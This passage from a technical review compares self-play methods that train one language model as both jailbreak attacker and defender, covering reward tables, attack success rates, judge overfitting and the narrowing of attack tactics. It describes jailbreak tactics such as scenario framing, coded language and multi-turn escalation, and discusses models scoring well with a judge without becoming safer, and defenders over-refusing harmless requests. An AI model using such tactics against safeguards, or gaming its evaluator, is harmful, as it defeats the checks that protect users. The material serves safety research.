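The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a seed prompt. A harmful seed should become a less obvious request for the same thing, and a harmless seed should become a request that looks dangerous but isn't. The same model then acts as the defender and answers the rewrite without seeing the seed. In both roles it writes out its reasoning before its answer, and neither the other role nor the judge sees that reasoning. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds. The rest go straight to the defender, so it keeps practising on ordinary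 requests.

The judge is WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The table gives the defender's rewards, with $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ both set to 1 for illustration. The attacker receives the negative of each reward.

| Prompt | Response | Harmfulness reward | Refusal reward | Total |
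|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If all the seeds were harmful, a defender that refused everything would always earn the maximum of 2. Because half of them are harmless, that defender averages 1, while one that can tell the two kinds apart averages 2. The attacker also does better when the defender refuses a harmless request than when it answers, so the attacker has a reason to look for the harmless requests that the defender is most likely to misjudge.

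A defender that responds to a harmful request with safe, related information receives a lower reward than one that refuses, unless WildGuard counts the response as a refusal. AdvGame's judge ranks the safe information above a refusal, which may matter to users who would rather have some help than none.

The labels also depend on how WildGuard classifies the rewritten prompt. Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels it harmless, and the defender gives a harmful answer. The attacker then earns 0 instead of 2 and loses a separate reward for keeping the seed's intent, which WildGuard also judges. The attacker does best with prompts that fool the defender but not WildGuard, so the defender probably gets little practice on attacks that would fool both.

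### Training one set of weights on opposite goals

Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, an online reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no separate network to predict rewards. The advantage of token $t$ in role $P$ (attacker or defender) is

$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})},$$

where $R_P$ is the role's total reward, $y_{P,i}$ is the $i$-th token of its text, and the sum is the usual KL penalty. The algorithm then subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation, separately for each role.

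Suppose the defender wins nine rounds out of ten, and each player earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Leaving the KL penalty aside, if the algorithm normalised advantages across both roles together, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 1. Each of the nine failed attacks would have an advantage of −1, and the successful one +1. The update would make nearly everything the model wrote as attacker less likely, and the model might learn to stop attacking. With separate normalisation for each role, the failed attacks get −0.33 each and the successful one gets +3, so the model learns to write more attacks like the one that worked. The Self-RedTeam paper calls separate normalisation critical but doesn't report a run without it.

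Training also includes a supervised loss to preserve the quality of ordinary conversation. Before training, the model answers 30,000 harmless prompts and writes reasoning that could have led to each answer. During self-play, it learns to reproduce these examples. With Qwen2.5-14B, self-play lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.91% to 20.99% without this loss and raised it to 38.09% with it. However, the loss makes the model less safe, increasing the success rate of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks from 27.2% to 37.2%.

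The private reasoning seems to cause much of the damage that the supervised loss repairs. For Qwen2.5-14B, the simplest version of self-play, which uses neither, looks like the best one. It scored 37.73% on AlpacaEval 2 and had a lower attack success rate than the full method on all four jailbreak tests, though it answered slightly fewer harmless requests that look like jailbreaks (94.8%, compared with 96.9% for the full method).

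The private reasoning matters more for Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the trained model answered 52.8% of these harmless requests. With reasoning alone, it answered 85.2%, and with the full method, which also includes the supervised loss, it answered 93.6%. Reasoning therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

### Self-play against training on fixed prompts

The main control trains the same model only as a defender, with the same rewards and supervised loss, on a fixed set of prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

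| Test | Before training | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest jailbreaks | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Attack success, HarmBench jailbreaks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | 36.91 | 35.50 | 38.09 |

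On WildGuardTest, training on fixed prompts lowered the original 16.9% by 4.7 points, and self-play lowered it by another 4.2. Self-play was also clearly better than fixed prompts on WildJailbreak, but not on DAN. The 2.6-point difference on AlpacaEval 2 is only slightly larger than the sampling error.

The 14B model is one of the better cases for self-play. Each cell in the next table gives attack success first for training on fixed prompts, then for self-play, both with the supervised loss.

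| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0 → 24.5 | 65.5 → 53.9 | 32.8 → 33.0 | 19.3 → 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 → 17.9 | 56.6 → 48.9 | 21.4 → 22.2 | 15.9 → 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 → 9.4 | 25.9 → 21.4 | 23.0 → 23.9 | 13.7 → 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 25.1 → 13.8 | 43.2 → 24.0 | 45.2 → 39.6 | 26.0 → 22.1 |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest with every model, but on DAN it helped only the Llama model whose refusals had been removed beforehand. The WildJailbreak test prompts and the seeds come from different parts of the same dataset, so the test may favour a model trained on rewrites of those seeds.

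Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Across eight trained checkpoints of the Llama without refusals, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 24.0% with a spread of 8.1 points. If ordinary Llama varies as much, its 4.5-point gain means little. The 19.2-point gain for the version without refusals is much more convincing, although that model started with almost no safety training.

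The control has a more basic problem. Self-RedTeam describes its fixed prompts as static attacks, but the only training prompts it lists are WildJailbreak's plain requests, harmful and harmless. It keeps the dataset's ready-made jailbreaks for testing. The fixed-prompt defender therefore seems to have trained on no jailbreaks, while the self-play defender trained on thousands. This comparison shows that training on rewritten requests helps, but not that the attacker has to learn. In AdvGame, an attacker that never learned to attack still produced most of the safety gain. Self-RedTeam needs a control with such an attacker, and another with a defender trained on the ready-made jailbreaks.

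### The headline figure and adaptive attacks

According to its abstract, Self-RedTeam improves the safety of models that have already had preference training "by up to 95%". This figure appears to refer to Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a relative fall of 95% but an absolute fall of six percentage points. On jailbreaks, attack success fell by between a third and two-thirds for the four models with preference training. Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the WildJailbreak prompts after training, down from 86.4%.

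Relative changes are a poor summary when the starting figure is small. In the same results, the Llama without refusals went from safely handling 1.4% of the toxic prompts in one test to 84.6%, which is reported as a 5,943% improvement.

The developers also tested three attack methods that adapt to the defender. PAIR, which uses a language model to revise a prompt until it works, succeeded about half as often against the 3B and 14B models as before training, and 39% less often against the 7B model. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, succeeded 13% to 40% less often.

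X-Teaming was far more successful. It uses one model to plan a conversation that approaches a harmful goal through several innocent-looking questions, and another to conduct the conversation.

| Model | X-Teaming before | X-Teaming after | PAIR before | PAIR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 62% | 29.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 80% | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 66% | 21.8% | 10.8% |

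After training, X-Teaming still succeeded in 62% to 80% of cases. The test covered only 50 harmful goals, so the improvements for the 7B and 14B models amount to four and five goals. Self-RedTeam's game consists of one prompt and one response, so the defender never practises on a conversation that turns harmful gradually. These tests don't include the model trained on fixed prompts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on adaptive attacks comes from self-play.

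### Training time and lost skills

Sharing one model saves memory, because the developer doesn't have to hold a second model of the same size. Self-play still takes longer than training on fixed prompts, because the model has to write the attacks before it can answer them. Without the supervised loss, self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes with Llama-3.1-8B, against 1 hour 51 minutes for training on fixed prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B the times were 2 hours 14 minutes and 1 hour 33 minutes. This 44–48% increase in time roughly matches the increase in training samples, since for every 100 seeds the defender writes 100 answers in both methods and self-play adds 50 rewrites by the attacker.

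Adding the supervised loss increases training time further. With it, self-play and defender-only training both took about three and a half hours for Llama, while self-play took 15% longer for Qwen. The full method therefore takes nearly twice as long as the fastest defender-only training, but still only two to four hours on four high-end GPUs.

Llama also lost some conversational quality. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 24.74% to 21.41% after self-play and to 22.64% after training on fixed prompts, so most of the loss comes from this kind of safety training in general. The score of the version without refusals fell from 19.70% to 16.34%.

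Qwen's AlpacaEval scores held up, but its scores fell on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, such as a length limit. The share of prompts on which the model obeyed every instruction, under the test's lenient marking, fell from 80.4% to 74.3% for the 14B model and from 63.4% to 54.9% for the 3B model. Training on fixed prompts with private reasoning lowered scores by a similar amount, and self-play without reasoning hardly lowered them, so the reasoning format is again the likely cause. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely changed.

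The developers compared Self-RedTeam with two other defences on the same models. Latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal activations, made Llama safer on most tests, but Llama answered only 0.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 94.8% for Self-RedTeam. Circuit breakers, which train a model's internal representations to cut harmful output short, protected Llama better than Self-RedTeam did on DAN and HarmBench but worse on WildJailbreak. They gave Qwen very little protection.

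### Checks against overfitting to the judge

WildGuard determines the rewards in training and labels the answers in several tests, so the model might learn to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer. The developers offer three kinds of evidence against this.

In the best check, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, a classifier from another family, but still tested with WildGuard. If the original gains came from exploiting WildGuard, the model trained with Qwen3Guard should do worse on WildGuard's tests. It did better on eight of eleven measures, and attack success on WildJailbreak was 44.1% instead of 48.9%. Both judges are classifiers of the same general kind and may share blind spots, so the experiment rules out exploitation of weaknesses peculiar to WildGuard but not of weaknesses common to both.

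The tests with adaptive attacks used judges other than WildGuard (GPT-4o for X-Teaming and a HarmBench classifier for the other attacks), and attack success still fell. This supports the claim that training made the models safer, but the gains against X-Teaming were modest, so WildGuard could still have overstated the improvement by a lot.

The third argument is weaker. The developers say that four test sets, including DAN and XSTest, score models against predefined labels, without a guard model. But those labels describe the prompts, so something still has to decide whether each response is harmful or a refusal. According to the paper, a classifier does this. The claim that the model improved on all four sets is also slightly wrong, because Llama's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

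Paulus and colleagues, who are competitors, ran a more informative check. They tested the Qwen2.5-7B model that Self-RedTeam's developers had trained and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives attack success before and after self-play.

| Test | Self-RedTeam's own results | Retest with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
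| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

On three of the four tests, the relative fall in the retest was between 41% and 47%, close to the original 41% to 43%. Researchers with no stake in the method therefore reproduced most of the gains using a stronger judge. They found no improvement on DAN. WildGuard may have misjudged the trained model's answers to those jailbreaks, or the two groups may have used different prompts from the collection. PAIR succeeded more often in the retest than in the original test, though training still lowered its success rate from 45.0% to 37.2%.

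### Replaying past failures

In self-play, a model can forget how to resist an old attack once the attacker moves on to new ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, try to prevent this by storing failures and training on them again. Their system, Safety Self-Play, also uses one model in both roles. They describe it as the first application of self-play to language-model safety, although Self-RedTeam came out in 2025.

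The attacker receives a harmful goal and writes a jailbreak, and the defender answers it. A language model scores the answer from 1, a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, full compliance. With $s$ for that score, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{att}}=\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{def}}=\frac{5-s}{4}.$$

They always add up to 1. If the defender earns less than 0.5, the system stores the attack prompt. If the attacker earns less than 0.5, it stores the goal. In later training steps, it draws stored items using the priority

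$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the item's latest reward, $n_i$ is how often the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the pool and $c=\sqrt2$. The first term favours the worst failures and the second favours items that the system has rarely replayed. When the model earns 0.5 or more on an item, the system deletes it.

In practice, the second term dominates. The pools settled at about 80 items each, and at that size the second term is about 2.96 for an item that has never been replayed and 2.09 for one replayed once. The first term can only be 0.75 or 1, because the judge's scores are whole numbers and the system deletes items with rewards of 0.5 or more. The severity of a failure therefore makes little difference until the item has been replayed a few times, and the system mostly cycles through the pool.

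The storage threshold also excludes some attacks that Wang and colleagues count as successful when they test the model. They count a score of 3 or more as a success, but an answer that scores 3 gives each side exactly 0.5, so the system doesn't store the attack. The defender revisits these partial failures only if the attacker happens to produce them again.

Six kinds of attack succeeded between 38.6% and 94.5% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, and between 1.3% and 3.0% of the time after Safety Self-Play. The rates after training were also below 4% for Llama-3-8B and below 9% for Vicuna-7B and a Mistral model. The baselines, at most ten per comparison, included MART and ACE-Safety, a newer method that also develops attacks and defences together. ACE-Safety came closest to Safety Self-Play, with rates of 2.5% to 5.2% on Qwen and slightly better results on three of the six attacks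 against Vicuna. The baselines did not include Self-RedTeam.

There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The tests score answers in the same way as the training rewards, with no check by a different judge. One result for Vicuna appears as 5.1% in the main comparison and 10.1% in the ablation study. Wang and colleagues also found that circuit breakers cut the success rates of all six attacks on Qwen2.5-7B to between 1.5% and 16.2%, while the Self-RedTeam paper reports almost no effect on the same model. The two groups used different attacks and judges, and probably different settings for the defence, but a disagreement this large makes it hard to compare numbers across the two papers.

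Safety Self-Play also trains only on harmful goals, 5,000 in all, and nothing in its reward discourages blanket refusal. Wang and colleagues report that their model refused about 25% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, compared with 28% to 36% for four other defences. This suggests that the model didn't learn to refuse everything, but the comparison leaves out the original models, so it doesn't show whether self-play made over-refusal worse. Qwen's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 79.5% to 72.6% after Safety Self-Play, whereas Self-RedTeam left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

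Replay seems to help. Averaged over the six attacks, the attack success rate against Qwen was 2.0% for the full system, 4.2% when it drew stored items at random and 5.1% without replay. For Mistral the figures were 5.3%, 5.6% and 6.5%. In Wang and colleagues' plots of the rewards during training, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirror each other around 0.5 without replay, and both tend to rise with it. The two rewards add up to 1 in fresh games, so the rise must come from the replayed items, where the model faces old attacks and old goals again and handles them better.

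### One model or two

Paulus and colleagues reject the shared design for AdvGame. They argue that when both roles share one set of weights, an update meant for one role also changes the other, and that the attacker may end up refusing to write attacks. Their more basic objection is that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

Models sometimes refuse when playing the attacker. The Self-RedTeam paper sampled thousands of rewrites for each model and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 25.3% of the time in this role. The version with its refusals removed still refused 7.2% of the time, and the Qwen models at most 0.11%. The paper attributes the problem to Llama's habit of refusing too much, but notes that Llama's defences improved anyway.

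For Llama, self-play did better than fixed prompts on two of the four jailbreak tests and slightly worse on the other two. It helped the version of Llama without refusals on all four, which fits the idea that a defender learns less from an attacker that refuses. But that version also had more room to improve. Qwen2.5-7B gained only a little from self-play although its attacker almost never refused, so refusals by the attacker can't be the whole explanation for small gains.

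Sharing weights doesn't have to produce a weak attacker. Wang and colleagues took a Qwen2.5-7B model trained as both attacker and defender and used it to attack other models. It succeeded 59.0% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 57.5% for Jailbreak-R1, a model trained only to attack.

The Self-RedTeam paper gives two reasons for using one model in both roles. Sharing keeps the hardware requirements close to those of ordinary safety training, and it makes the model search for its own weaknesses instead of learning the habits of an outside attacker. The first reason is sound. The second is plausible, but in the Qwen version of AdvGame the two players also start as the same model and only diverge later.

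Paulus and colleagues compared the complete methods and found AdvGame's defender much safer than Self-RedTeam's. On Qwen, attacks on AdvGame succeeded 8.5% of the time on WildJailbreak and 4.7% on HarmBench, compared with 41.1% and 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. But AdvGame also uses a different reward, compares answers in pairs, averages the weights, and has a 32-billion-parameter judge instead of a 7-billion-parameter one. It could use up to 768 GPU-hours per run, compared with 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam. The AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam trains on scores with GRPO but keeps the models separate. Its attack success rate was 22.3% on WildJailbreak, 14.9% on HarmBench and 31.7% on DAN, where Self-RedTeam's was 36.3%. This variant loses most of AdvGame's advantage on HarmBench and DAN, so separating the models probably contributes little to that advantage. On WildJailbreak, separation could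 explain some of the remaining gap, but so could the different reward or the stronger judge.

Paulus and colleagues' comparison on Llama is harder to interpret. They trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam, which scored 64.8% on MMLU, compared with 69.3% for ordinary Llama and 65.5% for a version of Llama with its refusals removed. Self-RedTeam hardly changed MMLU scores in its developers' tests, so Paulus and colleagues may have started from the version without refusals. AdvGame's defender started from ordinary Llama, and only its attacker had its refusals removed. This requires two models, because a single model in both roles has to start either reluctant to attack or without its safety training.

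The only direct comparison of the two designs appears to be an ablation by Wang and colleagues, who split their attacker and defender into independent models and let them train against each other. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the six attacks:

| Model | One shared model | Two separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.5% | 11.3% |
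| Mistral | 5.3% | 8.0% |

The shared model did better in all 24 combinations of model and attack, by 2.4 to 7.1 points. This is direct evidence against the claim that sharing weakens the defender, but the system had no harmless seeds, and Wang and colleagues don't report over-refusal for the separate models. A shared model that refused more in general would also do better in this comparison. They also don't say how they divided the training budget between the two separate models. Repeating the experiment in Self-RedTeam's game, with harmless seeds, equal compute and an independent judge, would give a much clearer answer.

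The objection that a shared model is inherently unsafe applies more to deployment than to training. The Self-RedTeam paper acknowledges that the trained model can still write attacks when given the attacker's instructions. It recommends a system prompt that tells the model to refuse such instructions, a classifier that monitors its output, and restricted access to the weights. With two models, a developer can deploy the defender and keep the attacker private.

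## Prompt generators that narrow to a few kinds of prompt

A prompt generator rewarded for difficulty tends to settle on one kind of prompt and repeat it. The theory predicts that a zero-sum generator with no term for variety will send a single prompt by the end of training. In practice, the narrowing can begin within the first 50 training steps, and the responder then trains little on anything else.

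### Why one kind of prompt takes over

Suppose a generator writes five kinds of attack equally often. Its average reward is 0.6 for the first kind, which the responder handles slightly worse, and 0.5 for each of the other four. Under the exponential update from the convergence theorem, each round multiplies the probability of a kind by $\exp(R/\eta)$, where $R$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\eta=0.2$, the 0.1 advantage multiplies the odds of the first kind against each of the others by about 1.65 per round. After ten rounds at these rewards, the odds are 148 to 1, and the first kind makes up 97% of the prompts.

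If the responder is frozen, the first kind still earns a reward of 0.6 however often the generator uses it, so the process never reverses. The neglected kinds are also hard to recover, because a reinforcement-learning update uses only the prompts in the current batch. A kind with a 0.1% share appears in only about one in five batches of 250 prompts, so the generator rarely earns a reward for it.

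If the responder keeps learning, its practice on the first kind of prompt lowers the generator's reward for that kind. Once that reward drops below 0.5, the other kinds give a higher reward. But the generator may then move to another single kind, so its prompts change over time while remaining narrow at every moment.

### Self-RedTeam's count of tactics

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* provides the best measurement of narrowing. It compares a generator trained against a frozen responder with one trained through Self-RedTeam's usual self-play, in which both roles change at every step. The researchers sampled about 250 rewritten prompts from each generator near the end of training, using the same seeds. GPT-4o then labeled each prompt with the most prominent of 35 known jailbreak tactics.

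| Tactic | Frozen responder | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the request in a detailed scenario | 86.3% | 27.6% |
| Playing the request down with softer wording | not reported | 29.8% |
| Implying the harm without stating it | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| Giving the request a moral justification | not reported | 10.7% |
| Using pseudonyms or coded language | 3.6% | 6.7% |

To summarize such a distribution in one number, the researchers use the effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where

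$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

is the entropy and $p_k$ is the share of tactic $k$. If a generator uses four tactics equally, $H$ is 2 and the effective number is 4. If it uses one tactic 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, $H$ is about 1.36 and the effective number is 2.6, although all four tactics still occur. The effective number was 1.9 with the frozen responder and 4.6 with self-play.

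A gap this large can't be due to chance in sampling the 250 prompts. The collapse was also more severe for harmful seeds than the averages show. With the frozen responder, entropy was 1.71 for harmless seeds alone but 0.90 for all seeds together. The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the average entropy of its parts, so if half the seeds were harmful, as in training, the entropy for those seeds was at most about 0.1. That means the generator used a single tactic for about 99% of them.

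Self-play prevented most of this collapse, but its generator still used just three tactics for 82% of its prompts. The sample comes from one stretch of training, so it doesn't show how the mix of tactics changed from step to step.

A second measure compares the prompts' meanings using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. By this measure, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than attacks from a generator trained against a frozen responder. Even with 1,000 different seeds, the frozen-responder generator drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns and social media campaigns.

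### Perplexity and novelty

The paper also claims that the self-play attacks are "genuinely novel", and its main evidence is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th of the text's $T$ tokens and $p$ is the model's probability for it. A perplexity of 8.62 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 12%, and 24.74 to about 4%. The researchers used the model from before self-play to measure perplexity, which was 24.74 for the attacks from the full method.

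The main text gives 8.62 as the perplexity for the generator trained against a frozen responder, but according to the appendix it is the perplexity for the untrained model's own attacks. A model assigns low perplexity to its own writing, so almost any training that changes how it writes will raise this number. The paper gives no perplexity for the frozen-responder generator, so the measure can't show that self-play finds more novel attacks.

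Stilted phrasing, grammatical mistakes and random characters would also raise perplexity, as would one strange prompt that the generator repeated 250 times. The only complete attack in the paper is in ordinary English, which is some evidence against gibberish, but one example isn't enough to rule it out.

In the same experiment, adding the supervised loss to self-play raised perplexity from 20.00 to 24.74 but slightly lowered embedding diversity, from 0.866 to 0.863. The untrained model had already scored 0.832 on embedding diversity, so self-play mostly preserved the variety the model started with. The count of tactics can't establish novelty either, because GPT-4o had to choose the tactics from a published list.

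### Diversity rewards

Two remedies have direct tests in which researchers trained with and without them: diversity rewards and a responder that keeps learning. Zheng and colleagues tested both. Their diversity reward is the average of two terms, each of which compares a new prompt $x$ with the set $X$ of earlier ones. The first measures shared wording:

$$R_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x)=-\frac15\sum_{n=1}^{5}\text{SelfBLEU}_X(x,n).$$

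SelfBLEU measures how many runs of $n$ words in the new prompt also occur in earlier prompts. The second term measures shared meaning, using a sentence-embedding model $\phi$:

$$R_{\text{Embedding}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x'\in X}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big).$$

The two terms detect different kinds of repetition. "Write a story in which a baker explains taxes" and "Write a story in which a sailor explains knots" share most of their words but differ in topic. "Tell me a tale where someone who makes bread describes the tax system" shares few words with the first request but has almost the same meaning.

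The paper's formula for the second term is a sum that isn't divided by $|X|$. If the code follows this formula, the penalty would grow with every prompt the generator writes, and after 1,000 prompts it would far outweigh both the shared-wording term and the safety reward. The code may well use an average instead. The formula also squares the lengths of the embeddings, which makes no difference if they have length one.

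Zheng and colleagues scored the diversity of the attacks that each generator wrote from three sets of harmful prompts. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Generator's training | Anthropic prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Frozen responder | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Frozen responder, diversity reward | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Learning responder | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
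| Learning responder, diversity reward | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Reinforcement learning against a frozen responder cut diversity by almost half on two of the three datasets, and the diversity reward restored most of the lost diversity. If the diversity score uses the same similarity measures as the reward, some of this recovery is automatic, because the generator was trained on those measures.

The generators' attack success on other models is better evidence. With a frozen responder, the diversity reward lowered attack success by 0.5 to 4.1 points. With a learning responder, it raised attack success by 3.5 to 6.7 points, and the responder became much safer. Variety therefore seems to help when the responder learns from it, but to lower attack success slightly when the generator could have kept using one successful trick. Zheng and colleagues also varied the strength of the diversity reward.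 Their responder beat ordinary RLHF at every strength they tried, and a moderate strength worked best.

### A responder that keeps adapting

The table gives much less support to the idea that a learning responder alone is enough. Without the diversity reward, replacing the frozen responder with a learning one left diversity at 0.52 on the Anthropic prompts, raised it from 0.40 to 0.47 on BeaverTails, and raised it from 0.49 to 0.66 on ToxicChat, the only large gain. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, a learning responder more than doubled the effective number of tactics without a diversity reward.

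The length of each player's turn may explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues trained the generator for 400 steps at a time while keeping the responder fixed, which gives the generator time to collapse onto one pattern. Self-RedTeam updates both roles together, so the reward for an overused attack can start falling immediately. The two studies also measured diversity differently, and neither varied the length of the turns.

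Self-RedTeam's experiments show that training the generator and responder together doesn't always prevent narrowing. Without private reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all the methods, including training against a frozen responder. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps the generator find different ways to rewrite a request. That is plausible, since a model that plans first has more opportunities to vary its approach, but the experiment doesn't show how the reasoning has this effect.

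Low diversity is also easy to miss in the safety results. For the Llama without refusals, self-play without reasoning gave the lowest attack success rates of any method, but the trained model answered only 47% of the harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. A generator that always disguises harmful requests in the same way may teach the responder to refuse any request that looks like that, even a harmless one.

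### Entropy terms and repetition penalties

The evidence for the other remedies is weaker because it rests on theory or on comparisons that change several things at once. The entropy term, which rewards a generator for spreading its probability over many prompts, appears in Zheng and colleagues' theory but not in their main experiments. Because the term counts texts instead of kinds of text, a generator that chose evenly among 1,000 rewordings of one request would have the same entropy, about 10 bits, as one that chose evenly among 1,000 unrelated requests.

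The usual KL penalty already contains an entropy term, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=-\mathcal H(\mu)-\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\log\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)\big].$$

The penalty rewards both variety and prompts that the reference model finds likely. Self-RedTeam sets its strength at 0.01, where the best policy in theory would multiply the odds of a prompt by $e^{100}$ for each extra point of reward. The penalty can therefore slow the collapse but would not prevent it if training ran long enough. Zheng and colleagues penalise movement away from the previous generator, so their reference moves with the generator and protects even less against gradual narrowing.

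Challenger–solver systems, which reward a generator for setting hard tasks, usually subtract a repetition penalty. In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues calculate the distance between two prompts as one minus BLEU, a word-overlap score originally developed for machine translation. They group prompts that are closer than a threshold, then charge each prompt

$$r_{\text{rep}}=\lambda\,\frac{|\mathcal C|}{N},$$

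where $|\mathcal C|$ is the size of its group, $N$ is the number of prompts in the batch and $\lambda$ is the strength. They borrow this penalty from R-Zero and justify it as a precaution, on the grounds that a reward for difficulty alone may lead to near-duplicates.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on its strength, $\lambda$. In the earlier example with five kinds of attack, suppose the penalty puts each kind in its own group. With $\lambda=0.5$, the rewards balance when the first kind has a 36% share and each of the others has 16%. With $\lambda=0.1$ or less, the penalty never exceeds the first kind's 0.1 advantage, so that kind still takes over the batch. The penalty also compares prompts only within a batch, and a generator can avoid it by rewording the same idea.

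R-Zero gives some evidence that such a penalty is not enough. Yu and colleagues found that the variety of its questions, scored using pairs of adjacent words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, even though R-Zero's reward includes the repetition penalty. The score later rose, but they attribute this to the questions becoming extremely long, since longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. Without a run that removes the penalty, it is impossible to tell whether the penalty did nothing or prevented a sharper fall.

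### Seeds and human examples

Another approach is to give the generator different starting material each time. Self-RedTeam starts each attack from a seed request. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) start from real code repositories and train one model both to insert bugs and to repair them.

In Self-RedTeam's frozen-responder run, the generator collapsed despite different seeds because it could ignore them. It earned a reward for keeping the seed's intent, but only about 60% of its rewrites kept it. Half the seeds are harmless, so a generator that turned every seed into the same harmful request would still keep the intent of 50% of them. The check compares only whether the seed and the rewrite are harmful, so a generator could change the topic and still pass.

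Wei and colleagues found that real repositories don't guarantee variety either. When they asked the model to insert bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They then told it to remove substantial pieces of code, and finally mixed that instruction with one to undo selected changes from the project's history. The mixture trained the best bug-fixer and the simple request the worst, although they describe the differences as subtle. The experiment properly compares the instructions, but it measures how well the model fixed bugs, not how varied the bugs were.

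They also turn failed repairs into new bugs, which adds the model's natural mistakes to its deliberate ones. They stop after one such step because further attempts would be more likely to overlap with existing bugs.

Yu and colleagues address R-Zero's narrowing with R-Few, a version that mixes in human questions and shows the generator up to five of them at a time. In their plots, the variety and length of R-Few's questions stay stable, unlike those of R-Zero's.

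The human examples are a likely cause, but R-Few also adds a short round of supervised fine-tuning for the generator and trains the responder only on questions it gets right 30% to 70% of the time. The ablations remove this fine-tuning, the difficulty filter or the generator's reinforcement learning, but none removes only the human examples, and they measure test scores, not variety. Yu and colleagues also describe a reward for staying close to the human questions, but their printed formula omits it, so it is unclear whether they used it.

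Human examples can also narrow training if they come from a narrow source. When Yu and colleagues took them from a single subject, scores tended to improve most in that subject. They present this as a way to steer training, but it also means that gaps in a small human sample could become gaps in what the responder learns.

### Controlling difficulty through one setting

A generator can also narrow under a reward that excludes impossible tasks. In the bug-writing game, let $s$ be the fraction of repair attempts that succeed. A valid bug earns

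$$r=\begin{cases}1-1.8\,s & \text{if } 0<s<1,\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\end{cases}$$

and an invalid one earns −1. The best bug is therefore one that the solver repairs only occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the solver makes $G$ attempts, the expected reward for a valid bug is

$$1-1.8\,\big[p+(1-p)^G\big].$$

With eight attempts, this is highest at a success rate of about 26%.

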